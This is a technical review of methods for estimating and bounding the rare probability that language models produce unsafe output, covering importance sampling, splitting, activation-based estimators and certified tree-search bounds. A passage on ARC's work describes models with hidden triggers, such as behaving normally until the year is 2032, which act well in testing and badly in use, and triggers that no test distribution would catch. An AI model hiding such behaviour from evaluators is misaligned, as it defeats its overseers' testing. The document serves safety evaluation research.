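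Some of the estimates are too small for any reference estimate to confirm. For one request to Phi-4, the paper gives a harm probability of 5.0 × 10⁻¹². At that rate, a tester would need 200 billion plain samples to expect one harmful output. The true risk may be that low, but the estimate could also be this small because the proposal produced only very unlikely harmful outputs and missed the more likely ones.

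The method also requires access to the model's internal parameters, so an outside tester can't use it on most commercial models. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single questions, with models that don't write out their reasoning. They give formulas for reasoning models and longer conversations, but every token of reasoning multiplies the weight by another ratio. The 2% discrepancy that gave a weight of 20,000 over 500 tokens would give about 10⁴³ over 5,000.

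### Checking much rarer events

To test estimates below 10⁻⁴, we need events whose true probability we can find another way. Yang and colleagues used the event that a particular token appears somewhere in the output. They sampled about a million ordinary outputs from the original model and, at each position, recorded the probability that the target token would come next. Adding up these probabilities in each output until the token appears, then averaging over outputs, gives the event's true probability, even if the token never appears in the sample. For one token with a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹, this reference value had a standard error of under 1%.

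They also trained a separate proposal for each event and measured its accuracy in orders of magnitude. Relative error is misleading here because an underestimate cannot be off by more than 100%. A method that always estimated zero would have a relative error of 100%, which looks better than the 450% for plain sampling in the 500-draw example. In one of their tests, the event with the worst estimates showed the largest apparent improvement in squared relative error.

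On GPT-2 Small, a language model with about 120 million parameters, 128 draws were typically enough to put 95% of estimates within a factor of 15 of the true value for tokens with probabilities from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁷. For 50-token outputs with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, getting within a factor of ten took about 1,100 draws, compared with 92 million for plain sampling. Training the proposal took far more computation than the draws did, but the total was still about 950 times lower than for plain sampling.

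The savings were smaller when the event was more complicated or less rare. The table shows the results for three chosen words appearing in a given order, again for estimates accurate to within a factor of ten.

| Probability of the event | Times fewer samples than plain sampling | Total computing cost, with training |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 12 | 59 times higher |
| 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 113 | 2.4 times higher |
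| 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 388 | 1.4 times lower |
| 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2,090 | 35 times lower |

When the three words could appear in any order, importance sampling reduced the number of samples needed by at most 196-fold, because the proposal had to cover every order. Harmful advice can take many more forms than three words can, and the outputs in these tests were at most 50 tokens long. The experiments therefore show that importance sampling can work at 10⁻⁹, but not that it does so for unsafe answers. They also suggest that training a proposal for a single context isn't worthwhile unless the risk is below about 10⁻⁴. Angell and colleagues spread the training effort by using one proposal for many requests.

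### Editing whole outputs

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, make outputs that score high on a property of interest common without using a proposal model. They cut an output at a random position and let the original model write a new ending. If the new version scores higher, it replaces the old one. If it scores lower, it replaces the old one with probability e^(−b × drop), where *b* is the strength of the bias and *drop* is the decrease in score. They repeat this many times, and in the long run each output *y* appears in proportion to p(y|c) × e^(b × score).

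They ran chains at several strengths and combined them with the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio, a method from computational chemistry that calculates how much to discount the outputs from each. They mainly wanted to estimate how often TinyStories-8M, a model that writes simple children's stories, produces something very hard to read. Using the same number of tokens, about 400 million, the chains reached probabilities orders of magnitude lower than plain sampling did. In one of the extreme outputs, the name of a character's friend turned into dozens of repetitions of "ru".

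The method needs only the model's outputs, not their probabilities, so in principle an outsider could use it on a commercial model that lets users continue a partial answer. But a chain can get stuck among similar outputs. Dorman and colleagues discarded chains that failed a standard convergence test, yet doubling the number of steps still changed some of the smallest estimates by nearly their full size. They expect those estimates to be right only to the order of magnitude.

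A yes-or-no judge also gives the chain no guidance until it reaches an unsafe output, because every score before then is zero. Dorman and colleagues recommend a smoother score that rises as outputs come closer to the property, but even that may not be enough. Yang and colleagues tried the method on five of their token events, with a score that rewarded outputs in which the target token was a likely next word. The estimates were close for events with probabilities of 6 × 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵, but the chains never found the three rarer events, which had probabilities of 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ or lower. Yang and colleagues were testing a competing method and did not tune it for each event, so a better-tuned version might do better.

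### Copying promising beginnings

Another approach, from *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024), works on partial outputs. The model writes many outputs in parallel. After each token, a learned "twist function" scores each partial output, and the software copies those that seem likely to end up with the chosen property and drops the others. The ideal twist function for our purpose is the risk of a partial output, which in the small example was 0.2 after "answer" and 0.0005 after "refuse". The product of the average weights at each step is an unbiased estimate of p(U|c), even if the twist function is poor.

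As with importance sampling, a poor choice of twist function can ruin the estimate's accuracy. Learning the function requires examples of the rare event, which are hard to get. Yang and colleagues tried a two-token lookahead instead of a learned function. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁶, it was slightly less efficient than plain sampling because repeated copying had left too few different beginnings among the samples.

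Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) try to preserve that variety in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. Their software periodically groups partial outputs with similar prospects of becoming unsafe, then copies those in sparse groups and removes some from crowded ones so that each group has about the same number. It divides the weight of a copied output among its copies and transfers the weight of removed outputs to the survivors in their group. The original model writes every token, so the weights don't include a ratio of two models' probabilities.

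They compared this weighted ensemble with twisted sequential Monte Carlo and Angell and colleagues' method, using 1,024 outputs per test on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives the mean and standard deviation, in percent, of five estimates. The last column gives the standard deviation that plain sampling would have with the same number of outputs, calculated from the reference value.

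| Type of request | Reference | Importance sampling | Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | Weighted ensemble | Plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59 | 1.79 ± 0.63 | 1.18 ± 0.54 | 2.23 ± 0.52 | ± 0.50 |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79 | 2.13 ± 0.72 | 0.79 ± 0.42 | 3.19 ± 0.76 | ± 0.60 |
| Illegal goods | 0.25 | 0.57 ± 0.13 | 0 | 0.31 ± 0.07 | ± 0.16 |

The weighted ensemble's estimates were closest to the reference in every row, but they varied less than those from plain sampling only for the rarest risk. At probabilities of a few percent, none of these methods is worth the extra work. The importance sampling results are weak evidence against Angell and colleagues' method, because the proposal in this test hardly raised the rate of unsafe outputs. For disinformation, it lowered the rate from the original model's 2.6% to 2.3%.

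In a more worrying test, on toxic children's stories, importance sampling gave less precise estimates than plain sampling would have. The reference probability was 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, and the importance sampling proposal produced toxic stories 45% of the time, with an effective sample size of about 750. By these usual measures, the proposal looked excellent. Yet over 40 repetitions with 14,336 outputs each, the estimates had a standard deviation of 3.7 × 10⁻⁵, three times the reference probability. Plain sampling would have had a standard deviation of 2.9 × 10⁻⁵, and the best version of the weighted ensemble had one of 2.0 × 10⁻⁵.

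A proposal also suits only the unsafe set it was made for. In another test, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after drawing the outputs, so that milder stories also counted as toxic. The importance sampling estimate was within 4% of the reference at the original threshold but 58% too low at the lowest one, because the proposal had rarely produced the milder stories. The weighted ensemble's estimates stayed within 15% of the reference. Revising the definition of unsafe output may therefore require drawing new samples from a new proposal.

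## What if the model is deterministic and the chance lies in its inputs?

With greedy decoding, a model gives one output in each context, apart from small rounding effects, so p(U|c) is either 0 or 1. Only the context is left to chance. To find out how often the model will do something dangerous, a tester has to estimate the share of contexts in which it does.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call this task low-probability estimation. The tester has a model *M*, an exact description of a distribution *D* over inputs, and a yes-or-no property of outputs. The aim is to estimate how often the property holds when it is too rare for plain sampling to detect. Wu and Hilton studied a simple case in which the model reads an input *x* and produces a single token, always the one with the highest score. They asked how often that token is a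 chosen target *t*:

P(M(x) = t), for *x* from *D*.

### When each question is the right one

Suppose a deterministic coding agent deletes its user's files on one input in ten million. Its risk is concentrated in rare contexts, as Model B's was, so drawing many outputs from an ordinary context would not reveal it.

If a tester already knows which requests are worrying, such as requests for instructions for making chlorine gas, p(U|c) is the better quantity to estimate. Angell and colleagues argue that current safety evaluations neglect it because evaluators look for inputs that cause harm and disregard unlikely outputs. Low-probability estimation is more useful when nobody knows which input would cause the failure. A deployed chatbot can fail in both ways. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that its risk may be an average over inputs, and fix the input only to study unlikely outputs separately.

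The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did this work, is particularly interested in models that behave well in testing and badly in use. Hilton's *Low probability estimation* (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* suggests testing for this with a distribution broad enough to give every situation the model could meet in use at least a tiny probability. If the estimated probability of a catastrophe were too high, developers could train the model to lower it.

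Testing would still miss some triggers. A model could produce unsafe output only when its input contains the prime factors of a number that nobody can yet factor, and any input distribution a tester could write down would give those factors practically no probability.

### Searching through inputs

Wu and Hilton tested two kinds of importance sampling. Both draw inputs that make the target token more likely, then reweight them by their original probabilities.

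Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) changes the probability of each token at each position in the input. It uses gradients, which estimate how much the target's score would rise if a given token stood at a given position. If *s* is the average of these estimates and *p* is the token's original probability there, the new probability is proportional to

p × e^(s/T),

where a smaller *T* means a bigger change. For example, suppose a token has probability 0.01 at some position and s/T = 4, while *s* is zero for all the other tokens. The token's new probability is about 0.36. An input that contains it there gets a factor of 0.01/0.36, or about 0.028, in its weight.

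ITGIS can't exploit combinations of tokens, because it treats each position separately. If the target's score is high only when the last two tokens match, raising the probability of any one token doesn't help much. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) deals with this by scoring whole inputs. It draws each input with a probability proportional to the input's original probability times e^(target's score/T). MHIS edits inputs step by step, much as Dorman and colleagues' chains edited outputs. At each step it proposes a new token at a random position, using the gradient to favour tokens that are likely to raise the target's score.

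Both methods have to find inputs that produce the target, which may be impossible. ARC gives the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Finding an input that gives a chosen result is computationally infeasible, but if we treat the output as random, we can immediately estimate the probability of that result as about 2⁻²⁵⁶.

### Recombining activations

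Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) doesn't need an input that produces the target. It uses the model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes on the way to its output. Just before the output, these numbers form a vector, and a final step turns the vector into a score, or logit, for each token. The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on *n* random inputs and record the *n* vectors.
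2. Rescale ("whiten") the vectors so that their coordinates have equal variance and no correlation with each other.
3. Find the shortest whitened vector that would produce the target. Split each recorded vector into a part *a* along that direction and a remainder *b*.
4. Combine every *a* with every *b*, and calculate the share of these n² candidates that would produce the target.

With 65,536 inputs, there are about 4.3 billion candidates. To avoid checking them one by one, the software sorts the *a* parts and works out, for each *b*, which of them would produce the target.

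The fourth step treats *a* and *b* as independent, but whitening guarantees only that they are uncorrelated. Suppose *a* is −1, 0 or 1 equally often, and *b* is 1 when *a* is 0 and 0 otherwise. They are uncorrelated, although *a* determines *b*. If the target appears only when both are 1, its true probability is zero. But a third of the *a* values and a third of the *b* values are 1, so recombining them gives an estimate of one in nine.

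### Splitting a rare event into common ones

Multilevel splitting is an older technique from physics that breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. To apply it here, give each activation vector a score equal to the target's logit minus the highest other logit. The model produces the target when this score rises above zero. Now choose nine rising thresholds, ending at zero, so that a tenth of all vectors pass the first and a tenth of those that pass each threshold also pass the next. The target's probability is then

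0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁹.

The software might start with 1,000 vectors and set the first threshold so that 100 of them pass. It discards the other 900 and copies the 100 that passed until there are 1,000 again. Then it moves each copy at random, without letting it fall below the threshold, and sets the next threshold. In ideal conditions, the relative standard error is about 9.5% for each factor of 0.1 and about 28% for the product of all nine. Plain sampling would need about 12 billion inputs for the same accuracy.

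*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) adapts this technique to language models as Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS). It uses 2,000 vectors and keeps about 40% of them at each level, so estimating a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes 23 levels. At each level, it tries 900 small moves per vector, each combining a random step with a pull towards activations typical of the input distribution.

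The pull requires a formula for which activations are typical. Parulekar and Liu use a Student-t distribution, a bell curve with heavy tails, for each coordinate of the whitened vector. GA-AMLS therefore estimates how often the target would appear if activations followed this formula. Like QLD, the formula assumes independence that whitening doesn't guarantee. Some of the vectors also may not correspond to any possible text.

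The shape of the curve can greatly affect the estimates. Parulekar and Liu checked 12 target tokens for a two-layer model that reads random hexadecimal digits. Only one of the 12 estimates was at least 1,000 times too low with their chosen curve, compared with 11 with an ordinary normal curve. The choice made little difference on two other input distributions.

### What the benchmark found

Parulekar and Liu used Wu and Hilton's benchmark. Its models are transformers, the standard design for language models, with only one, two or four layers. Their inputs come from eight distributions, including hexadecimal digits, Python snippets ending in a colon, and random English words. Wu and Hilton ran the models on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs from each distribution to get reference probabilities. The targets were 256 tokens per distribution with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵.

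Wu and Hilton allowed each method about as much computation as 65,536 runs of the model. With that many runs, plain sampling has only a 0.65% chance of producing a token of probability 10⁻⁷ at least once. Both importance sampling methods, ITGIS and MHIS, did better than QLD. ITGIS did better than MHIS on smaller models, and MHIS did better on larger ones.

However, Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates before scoring them. For each method and distribution, they replaced every estimate *r* with a·r^c + b, choosing *a*, *b* and *c* using the true probabilities. They did this because the methods often estimated zero, which receives an infinite penalty under their scoring rule. In practice, a tester wouldn't know the true probabilities and so couldn't make this adjustment.

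Parulekar and Liu scored the estimates without the adjustment and fixed a bug that had made QLD less accurate. ITGIS and MHIS now did much worse than QLD, because they often found no input that produced the rarest targets and so estimated their probability as zero. QLD avoided zeros but usually overestimated, especially for the rarest tokens.

GA-AMLS was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from token to token. Their standard deviation ranged from 0.7 to 3.1 orders of magnitude, depending on the model and the inputs, compared with 0.6 to 1.8 for QLD. Repeating a run gave nearly the same answer for the same token, so averaging several runs would hardly reduce the error.

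GA-AMLS also took 300 to 400 times as long as QLD for each target, and on the two-layer model it used roughly 40 times as many arithmetic operations as MHIS. Some of its advantage over the input searches may therefore come from extra computation. It also has to be rerun for every target, whereas plain sampling gives estimates for all tokens at once.

### How should we score an estimate?

Write *q* for the true probability and *r* for the estimate. The squared error, (r − q)², is a poor score for rare events because it hardly notices them. The Itakura–Saito loss, which Wu and Hilton used, depends only on the ratio of the two:

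q/r − ln(q/r) − 1.

It is zero for a perfect estimate and punishes underestimates much more than overestimates. (ARC's summary of the work swaps the two probabilities, which would reverse this.) Parulekar and Liu propose a more flexible rule, the shifted-power loss:

q^(α−2) × ∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with *t* running from *q* to *r*.

The small number ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, and α controls how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates. With ε = 0, α = 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss, while α = 1.5 gives the same loss to an estimate ten times too low as to one ten times too high. The factor in front keeps the loss for a given relative error about the same at any *q*.

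The table shows the scores when the true probability is 10⁻⁹. The last column uses α = 1.5 and ε = 3.5 × 10⁻¹², as Parulekar and Liu did.

| Estimate | Squared error | Squared error of the base-10 log | Itakura–Saito | Shifted-power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 8.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 1 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| 10 times too low | 8.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 1 | 6.7 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 times too high | 1.0 × 10⁻¹² | 9 | 5.9 | 59 |
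| 1,000 times too low | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 9 | 992 | 26 |
| 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁸ | Infinite | Infinite | 30 |

Under squared error, an estimate of zero scores better than one that is ten times too high, which is absurd for a safety test. The shifted-power loss is more sensible, but its penalty for an estimate of zero depends heavily on ε and also on *q*. With these settings, the penalty is 30 when the true probability is 10⁻⁹ and about 3,400 when it is 10⁻⁵.

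A good score should also encourage honest estimates from a tester who is unsure. Suppose the tester thinks the true probability is equally likely to be 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁹. The average, about 5 × 10⁻⁶, predicts the expected number of failures, and reporting it minimises the expected Itakura–Saito loss. The expected squared log error is instead smallest at 10⁻⁷, which is fifty times lower than the average.

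The shifted-power loss with α = 1.5 also favours 10⁻⁷, because the factor in front gives more weight to the rarer possibility. Parulekar and Liu are right that this factor gives nobody a reason to misreport a probability they know. But it does give an uncertain tester a reason to misreport, and these methods are needed only when the probability is unknown.

### The ranking depends on the penalty

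This table gives the average shifted-power loss over the eight input distributions. Lower is better.

| Model | QLD, α = 1.5 | GA-AMLS, α = 1.5 | QLD, α = 2 | GA-AMLS, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 67 | 17 | 8 | 670 |
| 2 layers | 54 | 51 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 layers | 47 | 28 | 857 | 4,547 |

When α is 1.5, GA-AMLS is clearly better than QLD on two models and about level with it on the third. When α is 2, QLD is better on all three, because the loss penalizes its overestimates lightly and the occasional severe underestimates from GA-AMLS heavily. Hexadecimal inputs alone account for more than 90% of the 20,500. ITGIS and MHIS have much higher losses than GA-AMLS and QLD in every case.

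None of these averages is impressive. Someone who knew only that every target had a probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ could answer 10⁻⁷ every time and never be wrong by more than a factor of 100. With α = 1.5, the loss for that answer is therefore at most 16.2, which is lower than every average in the table for that setting. With α = 2, answering 10⁻⁵ every time gives a loss of at most 8.2, far below QLD's averages on the two larger models.

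Such a guess would be useless in practice, because it gives every token the same risk and relies on knowing the range in advance. ITGIS, MHIS and QLD do provide some information, since all three did better than the best constant answer in Wu and Hilton's adjusted comparison. But without the adjustment, a few huge errors can make a method's average loss worse than that of a guess.

The reference probabilities are also uncertain. A token with probability 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 2³² inputs, so its reference value has a relative standard error of 48%. Parulekar and Liu therefore grouped the targets by how often they appeared. With α = 1.5, GA-AMLS still did better on rare tokens whose reference values were fairly reliable. For tokens with probabilities above about 5 × 10⁻⁷, QLD did better on the two- and four-layer models.

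Parulekar and Liu suggest raising α to between 3 and 6 for audits of catastrophic risk. Underestimates are worse in those audits, but a high α can favor a method just because it overestimates. It would be clearer to choose the more accurate method and then add an explicit safety margin. For GA-AMLS, that margin might have to be a factor of 1,000 or more.

### Estimates without any samples

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's average output without running it. They study multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks that alternate between multiplying a vector by a matrix of weights and applying a second operation, usually replacing negative numbers with zero. The weights are random, and the inputs follow a normal distribution.

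The calculation is easy for a single number. If it is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, replacing its negative values with zero gives a mean of 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. The next layer adds many such numbers. In a wide network these sums are close to normal, so the calculation can continue through the layers. This method, called cumulant propagation, tracks the means and covariances at each layer. More accurate versions also track higher-order terms, which measure how far the distribution is from normal.

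Wu and colleagues proved that, for networks of a fixed depth, their best method needs less computation than sampling by a factor of about the network's width. The proof holds only for polynomial activation functions and a high target accuracy. In tests on networks 256 neurons wide, the method beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the version that tracked the most terms did worse than sampling.

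The method did even better on rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated how often a value inside a network with four hidden layers exceeded 3, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. For probabilities around 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, the relative error was under 30%, whereas plain sampling would have had an error of about 1,000%. The method continued to beat all the alternatives they tried down to probabilities of about 2 × 10⁻⁸.

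This is an impressive result for random networks, but nobody uses random networks in practice. Training creates patterns in the weights, and the method can't identify which ones to track. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. The researchers expect the next step, following a network through training, to be much harder. They also say that their code often takes longer to run than sampling, because they haven't optimised it. ARC has since launched a public contest to improve the estimates for random networks.

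ARC eventually plans to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and train the model until that estimate is acceptably small. Ordinary training might never encounter a rare catastrophe, but an estimate calculated from the weights could still reveal it. In a first test of training with such estimates, Wu and colleagues taught a small network to imitate a random one. The method worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

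None of these methods is close to working on full-size language models. The benchmark for language models uses inputs whose tokens are independent, unlike real text, and its events are single tokens, which a filter could easily block. In principle, a long output can be reduced to a single token by asking a second model to answer "yes" if the output is dangerous, but the estimate would then have to cover both models and every step of generating the output.

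Estimating accuracy from weights is difficult even for tiny trained networks. ARC's *AlgZoo* collects trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, including a 432-parameter network that finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers. ARC would consider it "a major research breakthrough" to estimate that network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as plain sampling does.

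## Can the unsafe probability be bounded with certainty?

Sampling gives only an estimate of p(U|c), and even a 95% confidence limit can be wrong. A tester who can read the model's token probabilities can instead add up the exact probabilities of known unsafe outputs to get a lower bound that is certain. Working through the tree of possible outputs and labelling them also gives an upper bound.

The upper bound is the total probability of outputs labelled unsafe so far plus that of all outputs not yet labelled, since those could all be unsafe too. Both bounds are sound, meaning they always hold for the chosen judge and sampling settings.

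In the small example at temperature 1, the bounds converge quickly. Each model run takes the context and a partial output and gives the probabilities of what comes next.

| Model run | Newly labelled | Still unlabelled | Bounds on p(U\|c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the context alone | Nothing | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| After "refuse" | 0.98901 safe | 0.01099 | 0 to 0.01099 |
| After "answer" | 0.002 unsafe, 0.008 safe | 0.00099 | 0.002 to 0.00299 |
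| After the continued refusal | 0.000495 unsafe, 0.000495 safe | 0 | Exactly 0.002495 |

Four runs give the exact answer, whereas plain sampling needed about 40,000 outputs for a relative standard error of 10%.

Real trees are far too big to search completely. A tree for outputs of L tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of |V| tokens, has |V|^L leaves. A vocabulary of 32,000 gives about a billion possible outputs of two tokens and about 10²²⁵ of fifty. But nearly all of them have almost no probability, so a search might still cover most of the total probability by visiting a small part of the tree.

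### Keeping only the likely tokens

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) is an early attempt to bound this probability with certainty. At each step, its tool keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold or their number reaches a cap. It assigns the remaining probability to a dead-end state, then checks a PCTL formula on the resulting tree.

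One test measured the probability that Mistral-7B would use male terms when continuing a sentence about a player who won. The output was only five tokens long, with a threshold of 80% and a cap of 15 tokens per step, but the tree still had about 255,000 states and took over 13 hours to build and check. The result was 0.0365. This is a lower bound, because keeping 80% of the probability at each of five steps can leave as little as 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the total in the tree, and less if the cap is reached first. The true probability could therefore be above 0.7.

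In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) made the construction faster and used a language model to judge harm. They gave 100 harmful requests to four open models, all of which refused every request under greedy decoding. They then built trees eight tokens deep with at most two branches per step, giving at most 256 outputs per request. The harmful part of the tree had a probability of 0.211 for Mistral-7B, 0.004 for two Qwen2.5 models and 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B.

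Kapoor and colleagues count the discarded probability as unknown, so these figures are lower bounds on the chance that the judge classifies the first eight tokens as harmful. They aren't strictly bounds on p(U|c) for complete answers, because an answer that starts helpfully can still turn into a refusal.

Partial trees work much better when the unsafe outputs are all close to one known text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) measures how likely a model is to reproduce a passage from its training data with at most five tokens changed, added or removed. The search extends 20 partial outputs at a time, keeps the 20 most probable results after each token, and adds up the probabilities of all the near-copies it finds to get a lower bound. For one 50-token passage from *The Great Gatsby*, the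 bound was about 0.01, or 89% of an estimate from 10,000 samples, and took roughly as much computation as generating 20 samples.

This works because memorised text is very predictable. For a single 50-token output to have a probability of at least 0.001, its tokens must have an average (geometric mean) probability of at least about 0.87, and at most nine of them can differ from the model's first choice. The search is likely to find such outputs. Harmful advice has no single target text, and its probability may be spread over millions of wordings. Even for copying, Cooper and colleagues found that the upper bound from one version of their search was often loose, so they relied on the lower bound.

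### Searching for unsafe branches

If harm is rare, a search that always follows the most probable tokens will mostly find refusals. Nazeri and colleagues instead guide the search towards branches that are likely to be unsafe. For each request, they take 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses from an unrestricted model and record the tested model's activations on them. Subtracting the average activation on the harmless responses from the average on the harmful ones gives a direction that roughly represents harmfulness.

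The search then repeats these steps:

1. Score every open partial output by its probability and by how closely its activations match the harmful direction.
2. Run the model on the one with the highest score, and add its 10 or 20 most probable next tokens to the tree.
3. If the judge labels a new partial output unsafe, add its probability to the lower bound and stop exploring that branch.

After using half its computing budget, the method tries to find unsafe outputs by extending the most promising branches with the most likely token at each step.

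Step 3 relies on the prefix condition, under which no continuation can make an unsafe text safe. Without it, the sum could include outputs that the judge would pass once complete, and it might exceed p(U|c). The bound remains valid even if the harmful direction is wrong. A bad direction makes the search find fewer unsafe outputs, but each one still has the probability that the model assigns to it.

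In five of their seven experiments, plain sampling with the same budget of 1,000 tokens found no unsafe outputs. The budget allowed only about 11 to 95 outputs, so the 95% upper limits were between 0.04 and 0.28. The guided search gave lower bounds from about 10⁻³⁹ to 10⁻⁶, except in two settings where it also found no unsafe outputs. A lower bound of 10⁻⁶ is useful because it proves that a million uses would produce at least one unsafe output on average, but a bound of 10⁻³⁹ adds little, since softmax sampling without truncation already makes every output possible.

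Such a bound can be far below the true probability. In two other experiments, at temperature 1, plain sampling found unsafe outputs 2.5% to 10% of the time, but the guided search gave lower bounds between about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ and 8 × 10⁻⁹. In the most extreme case, the sampling estimate was more than 10¹⁴ times the bound, probably because the unsafe probability was spread over a huge number of outputs and the search reached only a few. A low bound from this method is therefore not evidence that the risk is low. The method can show that a model is unsafe, but it gives no upper bound that could show the model is safe.

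### Bounds from both sides

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025; revised November 2026) calculates both bounds. Its program keeps a list of every unlabelled branch with its probability and always processes the most probable one next. If the branch is a complete output, the judge labels it. Otherwise, the program runs the model once and replaces the branch with all its continuations. The bounds hold after every step, so the tester can stop at any time.

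The judge needs to read only complete outputs, so the prefix condition is optional, though the version on the project's website, Beaver, still requires it. When the condition holds, checking partial outputs saves work. In a toy example from the paper, a model writes shell commands, and the rule forbids commands that delete files or change permissions. After eight runs, the probability of breaking the rule is between 0.09 and 0.42. If the judge rejects a forbidden command at its first word, five runs are enough and the lower bound rises to 0.17.

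The paper gives the probability of *satisfying* a rule, so p(U|c) is one minus that probability. If the model satisfies the rule with probability between 0.58 and 0.91, p(U|c) is between 0.09 and 0.42. A context counts as "risky" if the upper bound on satisfying the rule is below 0.9, which means that p(U|c) is certainly above 10%. It counts as "safe" if p(U|c) is certainly at most 10%, which would allow a chatbot to give dangerous advice in one answer out of eleven. Otherwise, the context is left undecided.

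The program stops when no unlabelled branch has a probability above a chosen tolerance, ε. With a tolerance of 0.001, it would stop after the third run in the small example, because the continued refusal has a probability of 0.00099. The tolerance applies to each branch separately, so it doesn't limit the gap between the bounds. Three hundred unlabelled branches of probability 0.001 would leave a gap of 0.3.

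Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method that expands one partial output per model run can reach a given tolerance in fewer runs than one that always expands the most probable remaining partial output. Every method has to expand all the partial outputs with probability above ε, since any it skipped would remain unlabelled. A partial output is never more probable than its own beginning, so a method that expands the most probable first can reach all of these without expanding any others.

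A search that reaches a tolerance quickly can still be slow to find harm. Suppose a tester wants to prove that p(U|c) in the small example is above 0.001. Expanding the context and then "answer" proves it in two runs. BEAVER needs three because it expands "refuse", the most probable branch after the first run, before "answer". In a real tree, it could expand thousands of harmless branches before the first unsafe one. In that case, a guided search like that of Nazeri and colleagues could have an advantage.

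Wadhwa and colleagues compared the two methods on 50 contexts from each of two tasks, using their own implementation of the guided search. On toxicity, BEAVER certified 8 contexts as risky for one model and 47 for another, while the guided search certified 6 and 20. BEAVER also did better on insecure code. But contexts counted as risky only if their risk was above 10%, a level at which unsafe output is plentiful, and the guided search was designed for much rarer harm.

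### What BEAVER certified

The main experiments covered five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and three kinds of failure: revealing an email address from a leaked collection, writing insecure code, and writing toxic text. For each kind, Wadhwa and colleagues drew 300 contexts at random from a large set that combined requests with system prompts designed to provoke the failure. Outputs were at most 16 tokens long for email addresses and 32 for the other two. The table gives the results for toxicity, converted to unsafe probabilities.

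| Model | Average bounds on p(U\|c) | Risky | Safe | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.092 to 0.316 | 54 | 142 | 104 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.214 to 0.434 | 93 | 74 | 133 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.606 to 0.996 | 262 | 0 | 38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.683 to 0.969 | 281 | 1 | 18 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.763 to 0.978 | 279 | 1 | 20 |

The two Qwen3 models are certainly less toxic on average in these contexts than the other three, because their upper bounds are below the others' lower bounds. This ranking doesn't hold for other failures. Qwen3-4B was risky in 103 of the 300 insecure-code contexts, close to Gemma-3-12B's 117.

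For comparison, Wadhwa and colleagues built a sampling verifier, which draws complete outputs and adds the exact probability of each new one to the safe or unsafe total. Its bounds are also sound. On toxicity, BEAVER certified as risky 7.6 times as many contexts as the sampling verifier did, with less than a quarter of the model runs. On insecure code, it certified 1.2 times as many. On email addresses, the two methods reached nearly the same verdicts, but the sampling verifier needed 13 times as many runs because it kept drawing the same few addresses.

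The sampling verifier is a weak baseline, because a repeated output adds nothing to its totals. Ordinary sampling counts repeats as evidence and needs much less computation, provided the tester can accept a small chance of error. If the first two outputs in a context are both unsafe, the tester can be 99% confident that p(U|c) is above 10%. BEAVER's limit of 2,500 runs per context is enough to sample 78 outputs of 32 tokens. If all 78 were safe, p(U|c) would be below 3.8% with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. BEAVER's average upper bound for the least toxic model was 31.6%, so removing the remaining 5% chance of error makes the bound much less precise.

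The certainty also has a small exception in practice, because the proof assumes exact token probabilities but the software computes slightly different ones each time. When Wadhwa and colleagues repeated a test with the same settings, between 3 and 6 of the 300 contexts changed category.

### From one context to a distribution

Because the 300 contexts are a random sample, they can also be used to bound the share of risky contexts in the whole set. Each context is either certified risky or not, so the Clopper–Pearson interval applies to the count. For Qwen3-4B, 54 of the 300 contexts were certified risky, so with 95% confidence, at least 13.8% of all the toxicity contexts are risky. For Gemma-3-12B, the lower bound is 90.3%.

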